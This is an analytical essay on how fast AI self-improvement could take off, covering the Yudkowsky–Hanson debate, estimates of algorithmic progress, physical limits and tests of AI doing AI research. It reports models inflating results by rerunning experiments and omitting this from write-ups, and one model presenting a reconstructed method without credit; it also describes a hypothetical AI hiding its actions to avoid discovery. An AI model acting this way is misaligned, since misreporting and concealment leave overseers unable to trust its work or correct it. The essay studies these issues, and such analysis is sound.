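Yudkowsky's main comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. He says that a pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction existed one hour earlier. People had also built and tested other piles, but these produced hardly any power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than the one that worked. So even if technology improves in small steps, its effects can appear suddenly.

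Physicists describe a chain reaction by a number k, the ratio of the fissions in one generation to those in the generation before. For AI, the analogous number would be the ratio of one generation's percentage gain to the previous generation's. The gains shrink towards zero if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Forty generations, starting from a gain of 1%, would have the following effects.

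| k | Improvement after forty generations |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.99 | 1.4 times |
| 1.01 | 1.6 times |
| 1.1 | more than 50 times |

An innovation that moves k from 0.99 to 1.01 crosses the critical point, but hardly anyone would notice for a long time, while one that moves k from 0.9 to 1.1 has a much larger effect. The speed of the change then depends on the generation time. Forty generations last ten years if each needs three months of training, but less than six weeks if each takes a day. Runaway nuclear reactions are so sudden in large part because fissions follow one another in a tiny fraction of a second.

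The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a single innovation could change k. An innovation that let AI take over the last kind of work still done by people could change it a lot, as in the earlier example of the twenty insights.

But if Christiano is right that developers will build crude versions of any valuable ability early, k will rise gradually. Feedback could then become self-sustaining while each generation still takes months and people still do much of the work. Research would keep getting faster from roughly its present speed, with no dramatic moment at the critical point. Someone who expected this could forecast a takeoff from the rate of progress, without knowing exactly when k passed 1.

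Yudkowsky described how a gradual start might still end abruptly. A company first tries an AI on small internal jobs, such as helping to build other AIs. It then applies the next version to its own design, gets an exciting result, and gives the project ten times as much computing power. The jump comes partly from the company's decision to spend more. The AI's own choices could cause another jump. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might behave well to avoid discovery, while one that could hide everything might act immediately. In both cases a small increase in ability has a large effect.

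These examples show that a smooth rise in ability doesn't guarantee a smooth effect on the world, but they don't establish that one innovation is likely to take AI research from shrinking gains to rapidly growing ones. Gradual automation still seems more likely.

### What feedback does to a small lead

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said his comparison to a nuclear pile would fail if the work of improving intelligence were split among many places. A project with a small advantage would then still do only a small part of the work, so no single project would go critical. For example, a team that does 1% of the field's research and doubles its output speeds up the whole field by only about 1%.

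Hanson said that steady self-improvement gives no team a strong advantage, and he is right when r = 1. If efficiency doubles every six months, a team three months ahead is always half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival.

If r is above 1, the same lead grows without any special insight. Suppose two teams have equal hardware and r = 2, each takes six months to complete its first doubling, and one starts three months before the other. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the follower has finished about five. The leader is now 32 times as efficient as the follower, although both teams have followed the same path. If the leader had 4% of the world's AI research hardware and everyone else was three months behind, it would be doing more research than everyone else combined.

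Sharing doesn't necessarily prevent this. A rival that copies everything the leader does, but always three months late (roughly the current delay for the best open-weight model), falls behind in the same way. The leaks that Hanson relies on would have to speed up along with the research. By the end of this example, rivals would have to copy the leader's work within about four days to stay within half a doubling of it.

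## How large past insights in machine learning have been

The best record of past insights in machine learning comes from language models. By the leading estimates, the efficiency of training them doubled about twelve to fourteen times between 2012 and 2023. Most of those doublings come from one change of design, and many appeared only as developers used more computing power, so the record resembles the run of doublings a takeoff would need less closely than the count suggests. Most of the other changes that researchers have tested separately gave less than a doubling each.

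### Fourteen doublings in about a decade

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast training methods had improved. They gathered over 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective by the same percentage every year.

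"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over about nine and a half years, that is a gain of about 22,000 times, or fourteen doublings. Halving every 5 months would give about 23 doublings over the same period, and halving every 14 months would give about eight.

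We can't infer the number of insights from the estimate. The formula assumes steady growth, so one huge advance in 2017 could produce much the same estimate as a thousand small ones.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula also treats all laboratories in a given year as equally good. Some have better methods, which may affect how much data they choose to use. If the better laboratories use less data, extra data will look less useful than it is, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more data, the formula will attribute too little to the passage of time. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 93% or 16.5%.

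Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put the exponent on data, β, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too fast. If that were true of the whole estimate, there would have been fewer than two doublings instead of fourteen. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. It can't be right for the whole period, because direct comparisons show a larger gain than that from the transformer alone.

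Anson Ho has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he still guesses that software now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This figure includes gains from the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Ho finds the rate puzzling. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is a gain of twenty doublings, yet the two designs don't look very different.

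Other estimates add less support than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running one.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Whitfill recommended experiments, in which researchers can vary the methods and the computation themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran some in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and later revised their figures. In tests called ablations, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance.

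The target was easy, because a model could reach it with predictions of the next word fragment that were as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely ones.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step, not after it | 1.87 times | 0.9 |
| Adjusting the size of each training step separately for each parameter (the AdamW method) | 1.67 | 0.7 |
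| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 | 0.5 |
| A newer response function for the artificial neurons (SwiGLU) | 1.17 | 0.2 |
| A simpler way of rescaling the signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09 | 0.1 |
| A better schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 | under 0.1 |

None of these changes is worth a full doubling. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a much larger model for Canon layers, small additions that help a model combine information from neighbouring words. With these layers, a model with eight billion parameters matched the plain version's best exam score after about 30% less training text, a gain of roughly half a doubling. The paper warns that claimed savings of this size often shrink when researchers tune the older method properly.

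Gundlach and colleagues couldn't easily test three other improvements on such small models, so they took estimates from earlier work. They used efficiency gains of up to 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, about 1.7 times for better ways of splitting text into fragments, and up to 3 times for better data. Even with these and the switch to transformers, small models had become only about 76 times as efficient. That is just over six doublings, which leaves about eight of the fourteen unaccounted for.

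### A gain that grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing doublings by comparing the transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it, whereas a transformer can compare the words of a passage directly with each other.

The experiments covered LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The reducible error of both designs fell as a power of the computation used, but it fell faster for the transformers, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTMs.

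Halving the reducible error takes about eleven doublings of computation with a transformer (1/0.093) and about fifteen with an LSTM (1/0.067), so the gap in computation between them grows by about four doublings each time the error halves.

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the easy target used in the ablations, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, equivalent to choosing among about 80 word fragments. At the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017, the gain estimated from the fitted curves is about 77-fold, or more than six doublings.

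By contrast, a "retro" transformer with four parts reverted to early versions had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so these later changes seem to give the same gain at any scale.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide computation between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. A developer with ten times the computation would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this example. The two recipes perform about equally well at some moderate scales, but the difference between them grows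 as models get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain over an LSTM at 2023 levels of computation.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Mixture-of-experts models and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 3,360 | 11.7 |

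Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, a gap of 2.7 doublings. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small improvements that nobody tested could account for the gap.

### How many insights the doublings represent

One change supplied more than eight of the about twelve doublings in the table, and everything after it added just over three in six years, so the doublings can't be counted as one insight each.

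The switch from LSTMs to transformers combined several ideas, including attention and residual connections, which both came from earlier systems. The Chinchilla recipe largely corrected mistakes by Kaplan's team, which had worked with small models and left some parameters out of its count, among other errors. Correcting an error can be worth two doublings, but the same error can only be corrected once.

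Some of the doublings also came from using the same design with far more computation. If we combine the gains in the table but leave out mixture-of-experts models, a modern transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of computation and about 1,700 times as efficient at 2023 levels, a difference of four or five doublings.

A scale-dependent improvement can therefore look like a long run of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last but using no new ideas. The advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which is a doubling every 17 months, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2 times.

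Image recognition had shown a similar problem earlier. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimated that the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks. Choosing a harder target can therefore make doublings appear much more frequent.

Past gains are much smaller when computation is held fixed. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by today's standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they expect from ten years of hardware improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study and fixes computation at 10¹⁸ operations. It reports that efficiency doubled about fourteen times between 2017 and 2025 with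 the actual growth in computation, but only about seven times with computation fixed. The transformer accounted for nearly all of those seven doublings.

The transformer was as large an advance as Yudkowsky's argument could require, but it didn't help a small team pull ahead, because its inventors published it and developers needed ever larger computers to get its full benefit. The other changes look much more like Hanson's account of innovation, in which most improvements are small.

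### How reliable the large figures are

The weakest part of the calculation is the extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the 3,360-fold figure is for 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 100,000 times as many. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check the figure. Ho also points out that the transformer's advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

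Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or about nine to fifteen doublings. They add that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Kaplan's recipe, which also came from extrapolating from small models, is a good reason for caution.

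The main conclusion did not change when the paper was revised. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises the earlier version, which attributed 91% of the gains at 2025 levels of computation to the transformer and Chinchilla. The revised version attributes 88% of the doublings at 2023 levels to them.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) checks the size of the 2017 gain without extrapolation, using the translation results in the paper that introduced the transformer. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of that paper's two transformers did better than the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20 times. On English-to-French, the larger one matched a system that had used about 50 times as much computation. Both earlier systems combined several separately trained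 models, so the comparisons favor the transformer. A gain of 20 to 50 times, or four to six doublings, means the 77-fold estimate for 2017 may be somewhat high.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains of about 7 times for mixture-of-experts models and 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the earlier words. For a 10,000-word passage, full attention makes on the order of 100 million comparisons and sparse attention about a million. So a few other insights may have been worth two or three doublings each, at least for large models or long texts.

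The gain from mixture-of-experts models is one of the main points of disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues used a gain of 2 times. Forethought cites one later study that found 7 times at 10²² operations and another that found 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with scale. If 7 is right, the total rises from 3,360 to about 12,000 times, which is less than one doubling below Ho and colleagues' estimate. Mixture-of-experts would then be a third large improvement that depends on scale.

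Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes. The improvements they expected to work at any scale gave combined gains of up to 3.5 times. Those they expected to need more computation made the smaller models worse and gave roughly no net gain in the larger ones. A team that could run only small experiments might well have rejected some of the most valuable ideas of the decade. Large experiments also help teams avoid the opposite mistake. One OpenAI researcher says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

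*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual way of measuring progress is wrong. Economists often treat capability as the quality of the methods multiplied by the computation used in training, so doubling either one doubles capability. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case where better methods help only up to a limit set by the available computation. With 100 units of computation, raising the quality of the methods from 10 to 100 would make the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would add nothing more.

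The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, though they don't seem conclusive, and the size of that advantage in the largest models is still uncertain by several doublings. Data from existing models haven't settled the question either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models' test scores, had too few models at different scales to check for scale dependence.

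### When separate gains don't multiply

The formula for counting doublings assumes that gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing their modern transformer with the LSTM. If the separately measured gains multiplied, the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient (4.4 doublings), but at the easy target it was 7.9 times as efficient (3 doublings).

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four changes made after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55 times, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Similarly, removing one modern part from a modern AI system may hurt the system more than adding that part originally helped.

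The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures above come from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to 3.55.

If each insight in a chain doubles the effectiveness of the system as it stands after the previous one, the gains multiply by definition. Gains measured on other systems may not multiply in this way. An AI that searched the research literature and found ten ideas that had each doubled the efficiency of some other system might get far less than a thousandfold gain from combining them.

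### Improvements in data

A larger experiment from September 2026 suggests that the list of improved parts leaves out much of the progress since 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

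Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, which is 3.6 doublings. Better recipes, which include everything other than data, such as the design of the model, made it 3.7 times as efficient, or 1.9 doublings. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it supports the view that design has mattered much less since 2017.

The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were drawing on far more of the internet and using trained classifiers to select the most useful pages. In the terms of the original debate, this change is closer to content than to architecture, because even when a better classifier improves a system across many tasks, it does so by changing what the system learns from.

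These gains also did not fully multiply when combined. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives about 44, but the best recipe and data together improved efficiency only about 15 times, or 1.57 times a year. One possible reason is that better data and recipes help less when a model uses less computation, and the combined system matches the 2019 model with about a fifteenth of the computation.

Progress was also uneven. At the largest scale, one newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's, and one newer text dataset did much worse than the one from 2019, although the test questions may not have covered that dataset's strengths.

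Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from carefully chosen data, because they have room to learn from almost anything. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped small models but became harmful with enough computation. Patel and Han also think that the main benefit of better designs may have been to make huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and their small models wouldn't show that benefit.

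### What training efficiency leaves out

Training efficiency measures how much computation a new method needs to reach an old level of performance. It is much less useful for measuring new abilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without reducing the computation needed to train it. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the same calculation, saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The transformer has the same advantage because it processes a whole passage in parallel, so counting operations understates how much it helped.

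Reasoning models are the most important omission from these experiments. Epoch AI reports that the early ones did as well on science and mathematics questions as ordinary models trained with about ten times the computation. This is more than three doublings from one change in training, although the models take more computation to run. Earlier improvements of this kind, made after the main training, were usually equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training computation on the tasks they helped with. If such gains carry over to AI research, there have been more large insights than the ablations suggest.

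The benefit of training models to reason may also depend on scale. This training rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Ho thinks it would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

Other large gains in efficiency don't improve what the best systems can do. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training computation. This saved about five doublings, but it depended on training BERT first. It therefore doesn't count toward a chain of insights, which needs doublings that improve the best system.

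### Hanson's evidence from citations

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson proposed a different measure of an insight's size, which is how often other researchers cite the paper that introduced it. If a few huge ideas dominated AI, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. But he said that citations are spread in about the same way in every field, so he saw no reason to expect progress in AI to be unusually concentrated in a few large advances. He agreed that AlphaGo was a large advance, but thought it was in line with those of the previous seventy years of computing.

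In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the distributions for 14 fields followed nearly the same curve. On a curve of that shape, the most-cited tenth of papers receives about 44% of all citations.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan tested the claim on about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields (*Universality of citation distributions revisited*, 2011). If it were true, about 10% of the papers in every field would be among the most-cited tenth overall, after the same adjustment. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the study of paper and wood. Excluding uncited papers reduced the number of exceptions to 23 out of 176 fields.

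Hanson's claim is therefore roughly right for many fields but not for all. No branch of computer science was among the ten fields with the highest shares or the ten with the lowest, which fits his view. But these papers came out more than a decade before the deep-learning boom, so they are weak evidence about modern AI.

Citations also measure attention, so an idea that is ten times as useful as another needn't receive ten times as many. Two fields could have identical citation curves even if one depended on a single great discovery and the other on hundreds of small ones. Hanson allowed that lumpiness might differ between fields "in some more fundamental sense". Tests of efficiency are better evidence of how much an idea improved the systems that used it.

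Such tests show large differences between kinds of software. Ho and colleagues describe a survey of more than a hundred families of algorithms, many of which hardly improved while others improved enormously. Progress can also slow within one field, as it did in linear programming. Linear programming software became over a thousand times as fast between 1988 and 1995, about ten doublings in seven years. According to a later study, better methods made it only about nine times as fast between 2001 and 2020, just over three doublings in nearly two decades.

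## Whether enough further doublings exist and AI could find them

Progress in AI software could slow, as it did in linear programming. A takeoff driven by insights therefore depends on how many doublings are left and whether AI is good enough at research to find them.

### How far software could still improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how much improvement is left. It estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so this is about 40 doublings, with a range of 30 to 50.

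Forethought's estimate has two parts. The first compares AI with a person, whose brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought expected a future model, which it called GPT-6, to need about 10²⁹ operations of training. It made this projection in March 2025, before OpenAI released a model with that name. If an operation in the model is worth as much as one in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Matching human efficiency would provide about 17 doublings.

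The second part is the room for improvement beyond the brain, which Forethought estimates at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, or 13 to 33 doublings. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Brains also have to fit inside a body and coordinate through speech. They evolved through blind search, and some people learn far better than others, which suggests that the typical brain is well short of the best possible design.

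The first part, catching up with the brain, is more convincing because brains exist, but the number of doublings it would supply depends on how many operations AI uses when it reaches human level. If that number were 10²⁷, catching up would supply only ten doublings, and the total would fall from 40 to about 33.

There is much less evidence for the second part. Forethought's author said in a comment about a related study that the method was to interview people about possible gains beyond the brain and have others review the answers. He called the resulting limits "especially speculative". One item covers all the improvements nobody has thought of yet, which he added because a reviewer pointed out that there might be some. If only the first part is right, software has about 17 doublings left, enough for a thousandfold gain but not a millionfold one.

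Forty doublings of effective compute may also change a system's abilities less than one might expect. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary and equates them with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so each jump would take about eleven doublings.

A ceiling also doesn't show how large the steps below it are. Four insights that each brought a thousandfold gain would cover 12 orders of magnitude, and so would about 2,800 improvements of 1% each. The ceiling is therefore compatible with both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's.

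Progress could also stall long before the limit. In one of three scenarios that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings. This is the same thousandfold gain as in the original picture of a chain of insights.

### Gains that need better or more chips

Chips could supply many more doublings, but an AI can't get these by rewriting its own code.

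Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, called Landauer's limit, so one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per operation, which would allow about a three-million-fold gain in efficiency. Current ways of making chips might allow only a 200-fold gain.

Forethought treats energy as the limit on the number of chips. AI chips' share of the world's electricity might rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might raise the energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Collecting all of the sun's output in space would allow a further billionfold increase.

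| Source of the gain | Largest gain | Doublings | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | a trillion times | 40 | Training a new model, about three months |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 22 | Changing factories and making the chips, many months |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 300,000 times | 18 | Building factories, years |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | a further billion times | 30 | Building in space |

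How long each doubling takes matters as much as how many are left. If software improvements ran out after ten doublings, AI could still improve a great deal through better chips, but each round would take much longer. Chip improvements would also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so one project could hardly make them alone. Doublings from chips therefore support a worldwide takeoff better than a local one.

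### Counting the insights already found

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, tried counting insights instead of measuring efficiency. It listed major technical insights in the history of AI and their discoverers, and built an interactive model from the list. The model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights that improve a system without using more resources.

The Median Group's model, which Epoch AI explains in a 2023 review of AI forecasts, uses a list of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the language-model design that preceded the transformer. The Median Group fitted a straight line to the number of these discoveries since 1945. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches the total that guess implies.

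Suppose people have found N insights in T years, and these are a fraction f of all the insights needed. Then N(1 − f)/f remain. At the past rate of N/T a year, finding them takes

T(1 − f)/f

years. N has disappeared from the answer, so a longer or shorter list makes no difference if the discoveries are spread evenly over the same period. The next table uses the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 and an imaginary list of 100 insights.

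| Guess at the fraction already found | Insights remaining | Years to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 8 |
| 50% | 100 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 657 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 7,227 |

The guess determines nearly all of the model's result, and the history of AI can't supply it, because a list of past discoveries doesn't show how many remain. A user can enter a range of guesses instead of one, or choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a real chance that the total is enormous. In Epoch AI's review, the model gave only an 8% chance of general or transformative AI by 2050 and a median date after 3000. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%.

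The straight line is also doubtful, because discoveries might slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more people join the field. If AI did the research ten times as fast, the 73 years in the second row would become about seven.

The Median Group's model has two further problems when applied to a takeoff. It counts the insights needed to build an advanced AI, whereas the chain begins once AI does most of the searching. It also weights every insight on the list equally, although the transformer was worth more than eight doublings by one estimate and most later changes to it were worth less than one. The model is useful for seeing what a guess implies, but it provides almost no evidence about how many insights remain.

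### Rediscovering a human training method

Testing whether AI can find insights is easier than counting how many remain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

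GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they ran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out.

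This is a serious weakness for a chain of insights. An AI that mistakes a lucky result for a discovery, or presents it as one, would rebuild itself using a change that doesn't help and be no more capable when it starts the next search. People could check each result, but the chain could then advance only as fast as they checked.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results can't show whether they could have invented SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

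The comparison is somewhat harsh, because SDPO is a published success and many human researchers with 3,000 hours of computing would also have failed to find anything as good. An AI company could make thousands of attempts and would need only a few to work. But it would have to recognise the good ones, and in this test the models' own reports were a poor guide. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

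### Research without a score

Epoch AI's models had a number to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on questions where part of the work is deciding what to measure. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and more money for experiments. The people who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

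They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents also had reasonable ideas. Both human reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. So in this case, poor judgement about what to do next held the research back, rather than a shortage of ideas or money.

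The agents could get reviews from other AI systems, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use AI reviews to train AI researchers. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

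Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach. But one experiment, when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, produced nearly all the same failures.

The implications for a takeoff depend on how much AI progress needs open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick gains on narrow goals that a computer can score, such as making models cheaper to run, but don't think these will add up to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they were already known for this view, and that nobody yet knows whether open-ended research is essential for self-improvement. The two rejected papers will be much less reassuring to someone who thinks better models come mainly from improving scores on known measures.

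### What the mathematical proofs add

AI has done far better in mathematics. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of discoveries up to August of that year, lists three results on well-known open problems. Claude Fable and a human co-author found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the next century. An OpenAI model settled half of one of the hundred open problems Ben Green collected, and a person using GPT-5.4 Pro settled another of the problems.

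Some of this work seems to have needed little mathematical guidance. In Anthropic's account, which the survey quotes, an employee who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model, which led to a result connected with the hypothesis.

These results show that AI can find ideas that experts had missed for decades, which rules out the simplest form of scepticism, that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are also a reason not to rely too much on the failures in AI research tests, since the models tested were not the companies' strongest.

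But a mathematician can usually check a proof with far fewer resources than an AI researcher needs to test a new design. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is about formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, different inputs always give different outputs if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas is constant and not zero. Anyone can therefore check a counterexample by calculating that quantity and showing that two different inputs give the same output, without training a model or waiting for an experiment.

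Easy checking helps in at least three ways. An AI can make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Developers can reward correct answers in training, so the next model is better at finding them. And later proofs can safely rely on earlier ones, so errors don't build up. A chain of insights about AI design would need something similar, but testing a design often requires an expensive training run with a noisy result.

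But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. The survey also followed seven measures of progress in algorithms, most of them easy to check, and found no clear acceleration in any. One is the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which a tester measures by playing 20,000 games between each new version and an old one. Stockfish has improved by about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent jump. Another is the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The six improvements since 2010 lowered the exponent in that limit by only 0.0024, and people found all of them.

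By contrast, reports of security flaws rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. The survey suggests several reasons why progress might differ so much between fields. Companies may have spent more on AI in some fields, the problems may suit AI better, or firms may be keeping their discoveries secret, which is especially plausible for improvements to AI itself. Fields like chess programming may also have few large gains left for even a very good researcher to find.

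### One patch at a time

The publicly known improvements that AI has made to AI software look more like patches than deep insights. The last column of the next table shows how many gains of the same size, multiplied together, would make one doubling.

| Improvement | Found by | Gain | Number needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training | People | 21% less training time in one contest | 3 |
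| A faster program for training a small image-recognition network | Hiverge's AI system | 23% less time | 3 |
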